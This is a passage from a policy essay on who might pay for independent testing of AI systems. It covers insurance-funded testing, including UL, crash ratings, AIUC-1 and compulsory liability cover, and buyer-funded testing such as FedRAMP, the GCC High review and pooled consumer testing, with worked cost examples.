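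UL's standards have probably prevented fires, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for the breaker in 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other changes in homes and appliances could explain part of the fall. It also came after manufacturers had started paying for UL's testing in place of insurers, so it is little evidence of what insurers' money achieved.

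### Car insurers and crash ratings

Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety after the Second World War and still fund it. Nearly every US state makes car owners carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for much of the harm cars do to other people. This helps explain why the institute rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. The institute is a closer parallel for AI testing than UL is, because a dangerous model can also harm people who never chose to use it.

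Trout and colleagues say the institute's crash ratings and insurers' lobbying for compulsory airbags contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century. The drop is weak evidence for the ratings, because the institute didn't exist for roughly the first half of the century, and roads, seat belts and medical care also improved. Stronger evidence would compare deaths in high-rated and low-rated cars in similar crashes, or check whether carmakers redesigned their cars after the institute introduced a new test. The lobbying also suggests that insurers did not expect ratings alone to get airbags into every car.

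In the early 1900s, American lawmakers clarified employers' liability for workplace injuries and required employers to buy insurance. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so the decline was not entirely due to insurers.

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million a year, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 3%. The insurer can buy the $1.04 million assessment from the worked budget. If the assessment finds flaws, and fixing them halves the chance of a claim, the insurer saves

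(0.03 − 0.015) × $100 million = $1.5 million

The assessment is worth $460,000 more than it costs. It would break even if it lowered the chance of a claim by 1.04 percentage points.

A test can also pay for itself through better pricing, even if nobody fixes the problems it finds. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim and another has a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each the average, $3 million. The careful developer, whose cover should cost about $1 million, may then leave, and the insurer is left with the careless one, whose claims average $5 million a year. Insurers call this adverse selection. A test that distinguished the two would let the insurer charge the careful developer less, which would also reward care.

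The incentive to test becomes much weaker when the harm exceeds the policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay. The table applies the same $1.04 million test to a rare catastrophe. All the probabilities are invented.

| Harm | Annual chance without the test | Annual chance with it | Insurer's expected saving | Everyone's expected saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million accident | 3% | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
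| $10 billion catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.05% | $50,000 | $5 million |

A test aimed at the catastrophe would prevent harm worth almost five times its cost, but the insurer would lose nearly $1 million by paying for it. The insurer would break even at a policy limit of about $2.1 billion.

Insurers can also free ride on one another. If a benchmark costs $2.9 million, as LAB-Bench did, and prevents $5 million in claims across the market, an insurer with a fifth of the market saves only $1 million and won't build it alone. Together the insurers would gain $2.1 million, which is a good reason to fund tests through a joint body, as fire and car insurers did. According to an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood has more reason to invest in fire safety than any one homeowner, because it benefits when a fire doesn't spread.

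### Insurers are excluding AI

Much of the existing insurance for AI is accidental. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary cyber or liability policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an AI agent can't charge for the risk or ask for a test.

Many insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced new AI exclusions in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and agents, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety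 Champions*. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover.

Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She also said, in an interview reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but if she is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse the checks they developed for cyber policies.

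CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't tell which models their clients run, what clients use them for, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Better testing could therefore lead insurers to cover AI again. But an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies loses nothing when an AI system fails, so it has no reason to pay for the tests that might persuade it to restore coverage.

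### AIUC-1 and the cover on sale

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up trying to build testing and insurance together. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering problems such as leaked data and unauthorised actions (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). For example, it calls for filters that check an agent's output against its sources to reduce false answers.

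To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, a company must reach set scores in technical tests, which are repeated every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, none of which sets a required score. Trout and two of those colleagues disclose that they work for AIUC.

The voice AI company ElevenLabs has obtained a certificate and insurance for its agents. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said in InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that leading insurers were confident enough in the certificate to offer cover based on it. Their willingness to offer cover is a better endorsement than a paid review because they lose money if the tests are poor, though how much better depends on how much they have agreed to pay. If other insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less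 at stake than the fire insurers behind UL did.

Businesses can also buy other cover for their use of AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now include security failures caused by AI. Google works with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI cover to its cloud customers. These products are meant for ordinary business losses, though a cyber policy might pay for part of the damage from an AI-enabled attack, up to its limit. AIUC-1 leaves out controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't show that a frontier model is safe.

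Developers have some insurance of their own. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, and that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. So Anthropic's policies might pay for the first part of the loss from a catastrophe, but the company doesn't expect them to cover all of it.

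Developers are also difficult customers. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post by people considering such a business, explains that frontier developers are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and understand their risks much better than an insurer would. The post's plan was to sell to companies that use AI instead.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, July 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, with insurers taking the role that other proposals give to licensed private verifiers. An insurer would lose money on claims if it set its price too low and lose the client if it set it too high. Because its money would stay at risk throughout the policy, it would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it could make continued cover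 conditional on fixing problems.

The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, who would then have a client that wanted an accurate result rather than a pass. The insurer would base premiums on what it can observe before any loss, such as a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it. It would charge more when it was unsure of the risk, so developers could save money by giving evaluators better access.

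Policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would prompt the insurer to reassess the price. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Weil argues that the government could do both without judging which models are safe.

The proposal depends on courts or legislators holding developers responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims can't win damages from a developer, its insurer has few claims to prevent. Weil would therefore give insured developers no legal immunity, whereas some private-verifier schemes would grant it.

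Insurance can also make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can still reduce harm overall when a company was already taking too little care, for instance because it couldn't afford to cover the worst damage it might cause. Weil would keep developers responsible for part of each loss. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself, since this would leave no independent party with money at stake.

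### Pricing without a record of losses

Insurers have little claims data from which to estimate how often a frontier model will cause serious harm. They had a similar problem with cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI explains that organisations didn't have to report most incidents and often hid them to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers couldn't tell how common or costly the incidents were. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. AI is changing too quickly for insurers to wait that long, and they may learn little about new models from old claims.

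Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks without much data. They insured satellite launches before there was a record of losses, and formed pools in 1957 to insure nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They need a price at which they are willing to offer cover, which can be high when there is little evidence. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test results as a partial substitute for claims data and pool reports of incidents and near misses. There is a precedent in anaesthesia, where researchers used insurers' pooled malpractice claims to develop better safety measures.

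Insurers have little data on AI losses, which should increase their demand for tests. But a test score isn't a probability of loss. Even with a precise estimate of a model's time horizon, an insurer wouldn't know how likely the model was to cause a $100 million accident. It would have to charge a high premium to cover that uncertainty, exclude the risk, or guess at a price.

### Many claims at once

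Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But suppose all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in the model causes all of them to claim. The insurer's average annual cost is still $10 million, but it now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion.

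This is a realistic worry. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments, and they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, at least for now. The exclusion would protect insurers but remove their reason to test frontier models on behalf of the businesses that use them. Insurers would also need detailed records to show whether the model or the client's own software had caused a loss. Under Weil's proposal, the developer's insurer would cover harm caused by the model and so would have a reason to test it, but one defect could still produce thousands of claims against a single policy.

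### Insurers that ask for less testing

A developer would choose its insurer, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and it might prefer one that asked fewer questions. In theory, a lax insurer would lose money on claims, but the claims may come too late. Suppose an untested developer has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million claim, so covering it costs an insurer an average of $2 million a year. A lax insurer that skips the tests and charges $1.5 million a year will lose money in the long run. But it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.98¹⁰), and it would collect $15 million in premiums over those years while stricter rivals lost business.

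Weil acknowledges that having money at risk isn't enough by itself. He would require insurers to hold adequate capital, disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones. Disclosure would be especially useful because insurers otherwise have little reason to publish their tests. Trout and colleagues note that insurers and their clients sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting liability, and may hide findings that could become evidence of negligence.

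These safeguards need more public expertise than Weil suggests. A regulator needs some idea of how large the claims might be to judge whether an insurer has enough capital, and it needs to understand the tests to identify a false risk assessment. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, could do some of this work by refusing to back policies unless the developer had met an agreed standard. A government could also set a minimum amount of testing for every policy, so that insurers competed on price without cutting testing below that minimum.

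### Harms larger than any policy

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could, with some strain, cover a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. Weil uses an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A developer and its insurer would both go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe that large, so neither has enough reason to prevent one. Weil accepts this and limits the insurance requirement to harms that private capital can pay for. He would keep public oversight of the rest.

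He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of harm. For example, stronger containment of models during tests could prevent a small cyberattack or a much larger one. This is a good argument for funding containment and security, but it applies less well to biological risks. An insurer worried about chatbot errors and minor hacking has no reason to fund another $1.9 million laboratory trial.

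Developers could cover some larger losses together. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of every licensed US reactor can owe money after an accident at any one of them. Suppose five AI developers had to share the $10 billion catastrophe in the table equally. The $1.04 million test would save each developer $1 million in expected payments and cost each $208,000, so the test would be worth buying if each could pay its $2 billion share. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that shared liability would also encourage developers to monitor one another and share safety research.

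In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani and two AIUC colleagues propose a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would set standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Developers would have their own money at stake, but they would own the body judging them and might agree to treat one another leniently. AIUC could also have a conflict of interest if it helped run an insurer that covered Anthropic, since one of Anthropic's founders is an investor in AIUC.

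Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors would put up cash and receive regular payments, but lose the cash if a defined disaster occurred (AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*). Trout and colleagues point out that investors would buy the bonds only after someone had assessed the risk, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

The remaining option is a government backstop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies, and airlines and builders couldn't get the cover they needed. Congress responded with a programme in which the government shares the cost of extreme losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a version for frontier AI with three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst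 disasters.

A free government backstop would weaken developers' incentive to test for catastrophic risks, because they would save the cost of testing while taxpayers bore most of the risk. Trout (2024) instead proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on its computing power, with independent experts modelling the risk. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same amount for training runs of the same size. The government could reward developers for reducing the risks that private insurers can't cover by discounting the fee when evaluators it had chosen reported good results.

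## Customers and government buyers as funders of testing

Customers can test a product themselves, demand a certificate that the seller pays for, or share the cost of a test with other customers. All three count as customer funding, since sellers can pass the cost of a certificate on in their prices, but each puts different people in charge of the tester.

| Arrangement | Who hires the tester | Example |
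|---|---|---|
| The buyer tests the product | The buyer | An agency tries a chatbot on its own documents |
| The buyer demands a certificate | Usually the seller | FedRAMP approval of cloud services, AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents |
| Buyers share the cost | A body that the buyers fund | Consumer Reports |

### How the US government approves cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, including many AI products, for federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set it up in 2011 so that each agency would not have to vet every service from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs it.

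A cloud provider seeking FedRAMP approval hires an assessor from FedRAMP's list of recognised firms. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this saves taxpayers money by making providers pay for the initial assessment. On the older of two approval routes, the provider also needs a sponsoring agency. The agency reads the assessor's report and decides whether to accept the risk, then FedRAMP reviews the file and lists the service as approved. The agency could choose its own assessor, but FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* notes that agencies on this route mostly rely on the assessor to oversee the assessment for them.

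Other agencies can then reuse the file. Under 2024 guidance published by FedRAMP, they must presume that the assessment is adequate, but each must still issue its own authorisation. An agency can assess the product further if it has special security needs or finds the file seriously deficient.

By April 2023, FedRAMP had approved 300 services, and 24 major agencies had used its approvals 1,478 times, or almost five times per service, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). But the first agency to sponsor a service bears much of the cost, so each agency was better off waiting for another to go first. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored. Four providers told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, and GAO heard that agencies wanted to use the services without paying to sponsor them.

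Reuse of approvals has other limits. GAO's David Hinchman told Federal News Network that agencies' trust in one another's approvals was not working as well as people would like. Nine agencies were still using some unapproved services in late 2022.

Providers usually spend more than agencies do. Eight providers told GAO that getting approved cost an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million. These estimates aren't fully comparable because some included the cost of rebuilding the service, while others covered little more than the assessor's bill, which was about $367,000 for one provider.

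### What Microsoft's assessors told FedRAMP in private

ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired two assessors, Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both recommended the product, but in 2020 both admitted privately that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

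FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to raise them with their clients, evidently because it suspected that the formal reports left things out. GSA maintains that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. But a former Microsoft employee compared the company's role in its assessments to ["leading the witness"](ProPublica).

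FedRAMP spent three years asking Microsoft how its GCC High cloud product encrypted data as it moved between servers, then ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High that December anyway, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams FedRAMP wanted.

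One of those agencies was the Justice Department, which had approved the product in early 2020. Its chief information officer later pressed FedRAMP to finish its review. A buyer wants an accurate test before it commits to a product. But once it has moved thousands of staff onto the product, a bad result means an expensive replacement and an embarrassing explanation, so the buyer and the seller may both want the product to pass.

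GCC High is a single, unusual case, so it can't show how often assessors hold back. Providers interviewed by GAO had milder complaints. Two said that assessors interpreted the rules inconsistently, and another had trouble finding an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. Providers evidently compare assessors before choosing one, though not necessarily to find a lenient one.

### What the redesign changed

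In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x, which it opened to all providers in summer 2026. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older route in June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers using 20x don't need an agency sponsor, so no agency has to bear the cost of going first. But this also means that no sponsoring agency reads the file closely before FedRAMP approves it.

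FedRAMP 20x should improve the tests because it measures security outcomes instead of relying on written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. Every class of service except the entry-level one needs an assessment each year. FedRAMP can do the assessment itself, but describes this as "extremely rare".

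The provider still hires the assessor, and the provider now has a larger part in presenting the findings. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report. Instead, the assessor gives its summaries to the provider, which puts them in its own file for FedRAMP and the agencies. The provider may change the presentation but not the meaning, and the assessor has to check that its client has not changed the meaning.

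Other rules protect assessors' independence. FedRAMP (2026) bars a firm from assessing a service within two years of advising on it, and can withdraw recognition from firms that do poor work. But an assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years to stay recognised, which gives a small firm another reason to keep its clients happy.

FedRAMP doesn't know what assessors charge, even though the law requires it to review the cost of assessments. In January 2026 it proposed collecting the figures because it had ["no insight into these costs"](FedRAMP), but it dropped the plan a month later. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) explains that commenters considered the fees a private matter between companies, and some warned that companies might falsify the figures. So FedRAMP can't spot suspiciously low fees like the ones in Gujarat.

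FedRAMP also has few people to check assessors' work. ProPublica reported in 2026 that it had about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. OMB wrote in 2024 that FedRAMP "must be an expert program" able to validate providers' claims. GSA now describes FedRAMP's role as making sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves, but agencies often lack the staff to do so.

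AI companies are among the first users of the new route. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full certificate at the level most cloud services need. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held pilot certificates, and a product from Anthropic was among nearly 100 in the queue. These certificates cover how well a service protects government data, not whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon.

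### Testing AI models before buying them

Agencies have to do some testing of their own. In April 2025, OMB told them to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's rights or safety, before using it. An agency that can't inspect a model can query it and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try several developers' models for free.

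Such tests can be cheap. Trying five models on 500 office tasks would cost about $5,000 at the $2 a run that Kapoor and Stroebl reported. A large company can run the same kind of test on tasks from its own work, but it has little reason to publish the results, since they would also help its competitors choose a supplier.

The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to what an agency has at stake, but a very low price can make testing seem unnecessary. In 2025, the government negotiated deals that let agencies use ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to ProPublica. Even a $20 benchmark run costs more than any of these. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had earlier given agencies free security upgrades that were costly to abandon when the trial ended, and GSA warns that AI usage costs can grow quickly.

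Agencies can also choose a supplier before anyone has assessed its security. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that cloud vendors don't need an existing FedRAMP certificate to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This helps small vendors, which might otherwise spend $1 million or more on approval before they have a customer. It also risks repeating what happened with GCC High, unless the agency waits for the assessment before using the service and can cancel the contract if the results are poor.

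### Sharing the cost of a test

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys products in ordinary shops, tests them and publishes ratings. Subscribers and donors provide much of its money, and it takes no advertising. A manufacturer can't cut off its funding or refuse it access to its products. A similar body could test AI models once they are on sale.

Subscriptions work for funding washing machine tests because subscribers mainly want to know which machine to buy. They work less well when a test leads the manufacturer to fix a fault for everyone. Suppose 2,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance this year of losing $500,000 to a hidden flaw. The $1.04 million assessment from the worked budget would find the flaw, and the developer would fix it.

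Value to one customer = 1% × $500,000 = $5,000

Value to all customers = 2,000 × $5,000 = $10 million

The test is worth almost ten times its cost to the 2,000 customers combined, but a customer that paid for it alone would recover only about half a cent per dollar spent. If all 2,000 split the bill, each would pay $520 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000, and a group of 208 could split it and break even. But the fix reaches every customer, including those that didn't pay, so each would rather leave the bill to the others.

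A very large customer could solve this by paying for the whole test itself. It would break even if it had as much at stake as 208 ordinary customers, as a national government or a big bank might. Otherwise, the developer could buy the test and add $520 to each customer's price. That would end the free riding, which may be why certificates are more common than subscriptions, but it would also let the developer choose the tester. Customers could avoid this by having the developer collect the money while a body of their own chooses the tester.

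None of this pays for tests of harm to people who aren't customers. In the insurance example, a $1.04 million test prevented an expected $5 million of damage from a $10 billion catastrophe. If the model's customers would suffer 1% of that damage, the test is worth only $50,000 to all of them together, so they wouldn't buy it even if they cooperated perfectly. Unlike other customers, a government answers to the public, but an official buying software for a tax office has a budget for that office's needs, not for preventing pandemics.

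### Promising to buy evaluations in advance

Governments could create demand for tests that customers won't buy. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend accreditation, public tools, clear guidelines and help connecting evaluators with AI companies. These measures would make evaluations easier to sell, but evaluators would still have to write expensive tasks without knowing whether anyone would pay for them.

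An advance purchase commitment would remove much of that risk. The government would promise to buy a certain number of evaluations at a fixed price, provided they met a published standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment, pledging $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries so that manufacturers would have a reason to supply them.

In the worked budget, an evaluator spends $480,000 on tasks and human baselines, then $557,600 on each model it tests. If a government offered $700,000 per model, the evaluator would lose $337,600 if the government bought only one evaluation, but make $89,600 if it promised to buy four. The government would pay only for evaluations that were delivered, so a small evaluator would still need a loan or a grant to get started.

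The standard would be hard to write because a set of tasks soon becomes too easy for newer models, whereas a vaccine that works this year will probably work next year. The contract would therefore have to pay for new tasks as models improved, and pay the same whatever the result.

A government that buys AI could require developers, as a condition of sale, to give an evaluator of its choice access to unreleased models. The tests could cover dangers to the public as well as to the agency buying the model. A developer might refuse if federal sales were a small share of its revenue, such as $50 million out of $10 billion, or 0.5%. The government would also have to insist on the tests before its agencies came to depend on the model, while it could still credibly threaten to buy another.
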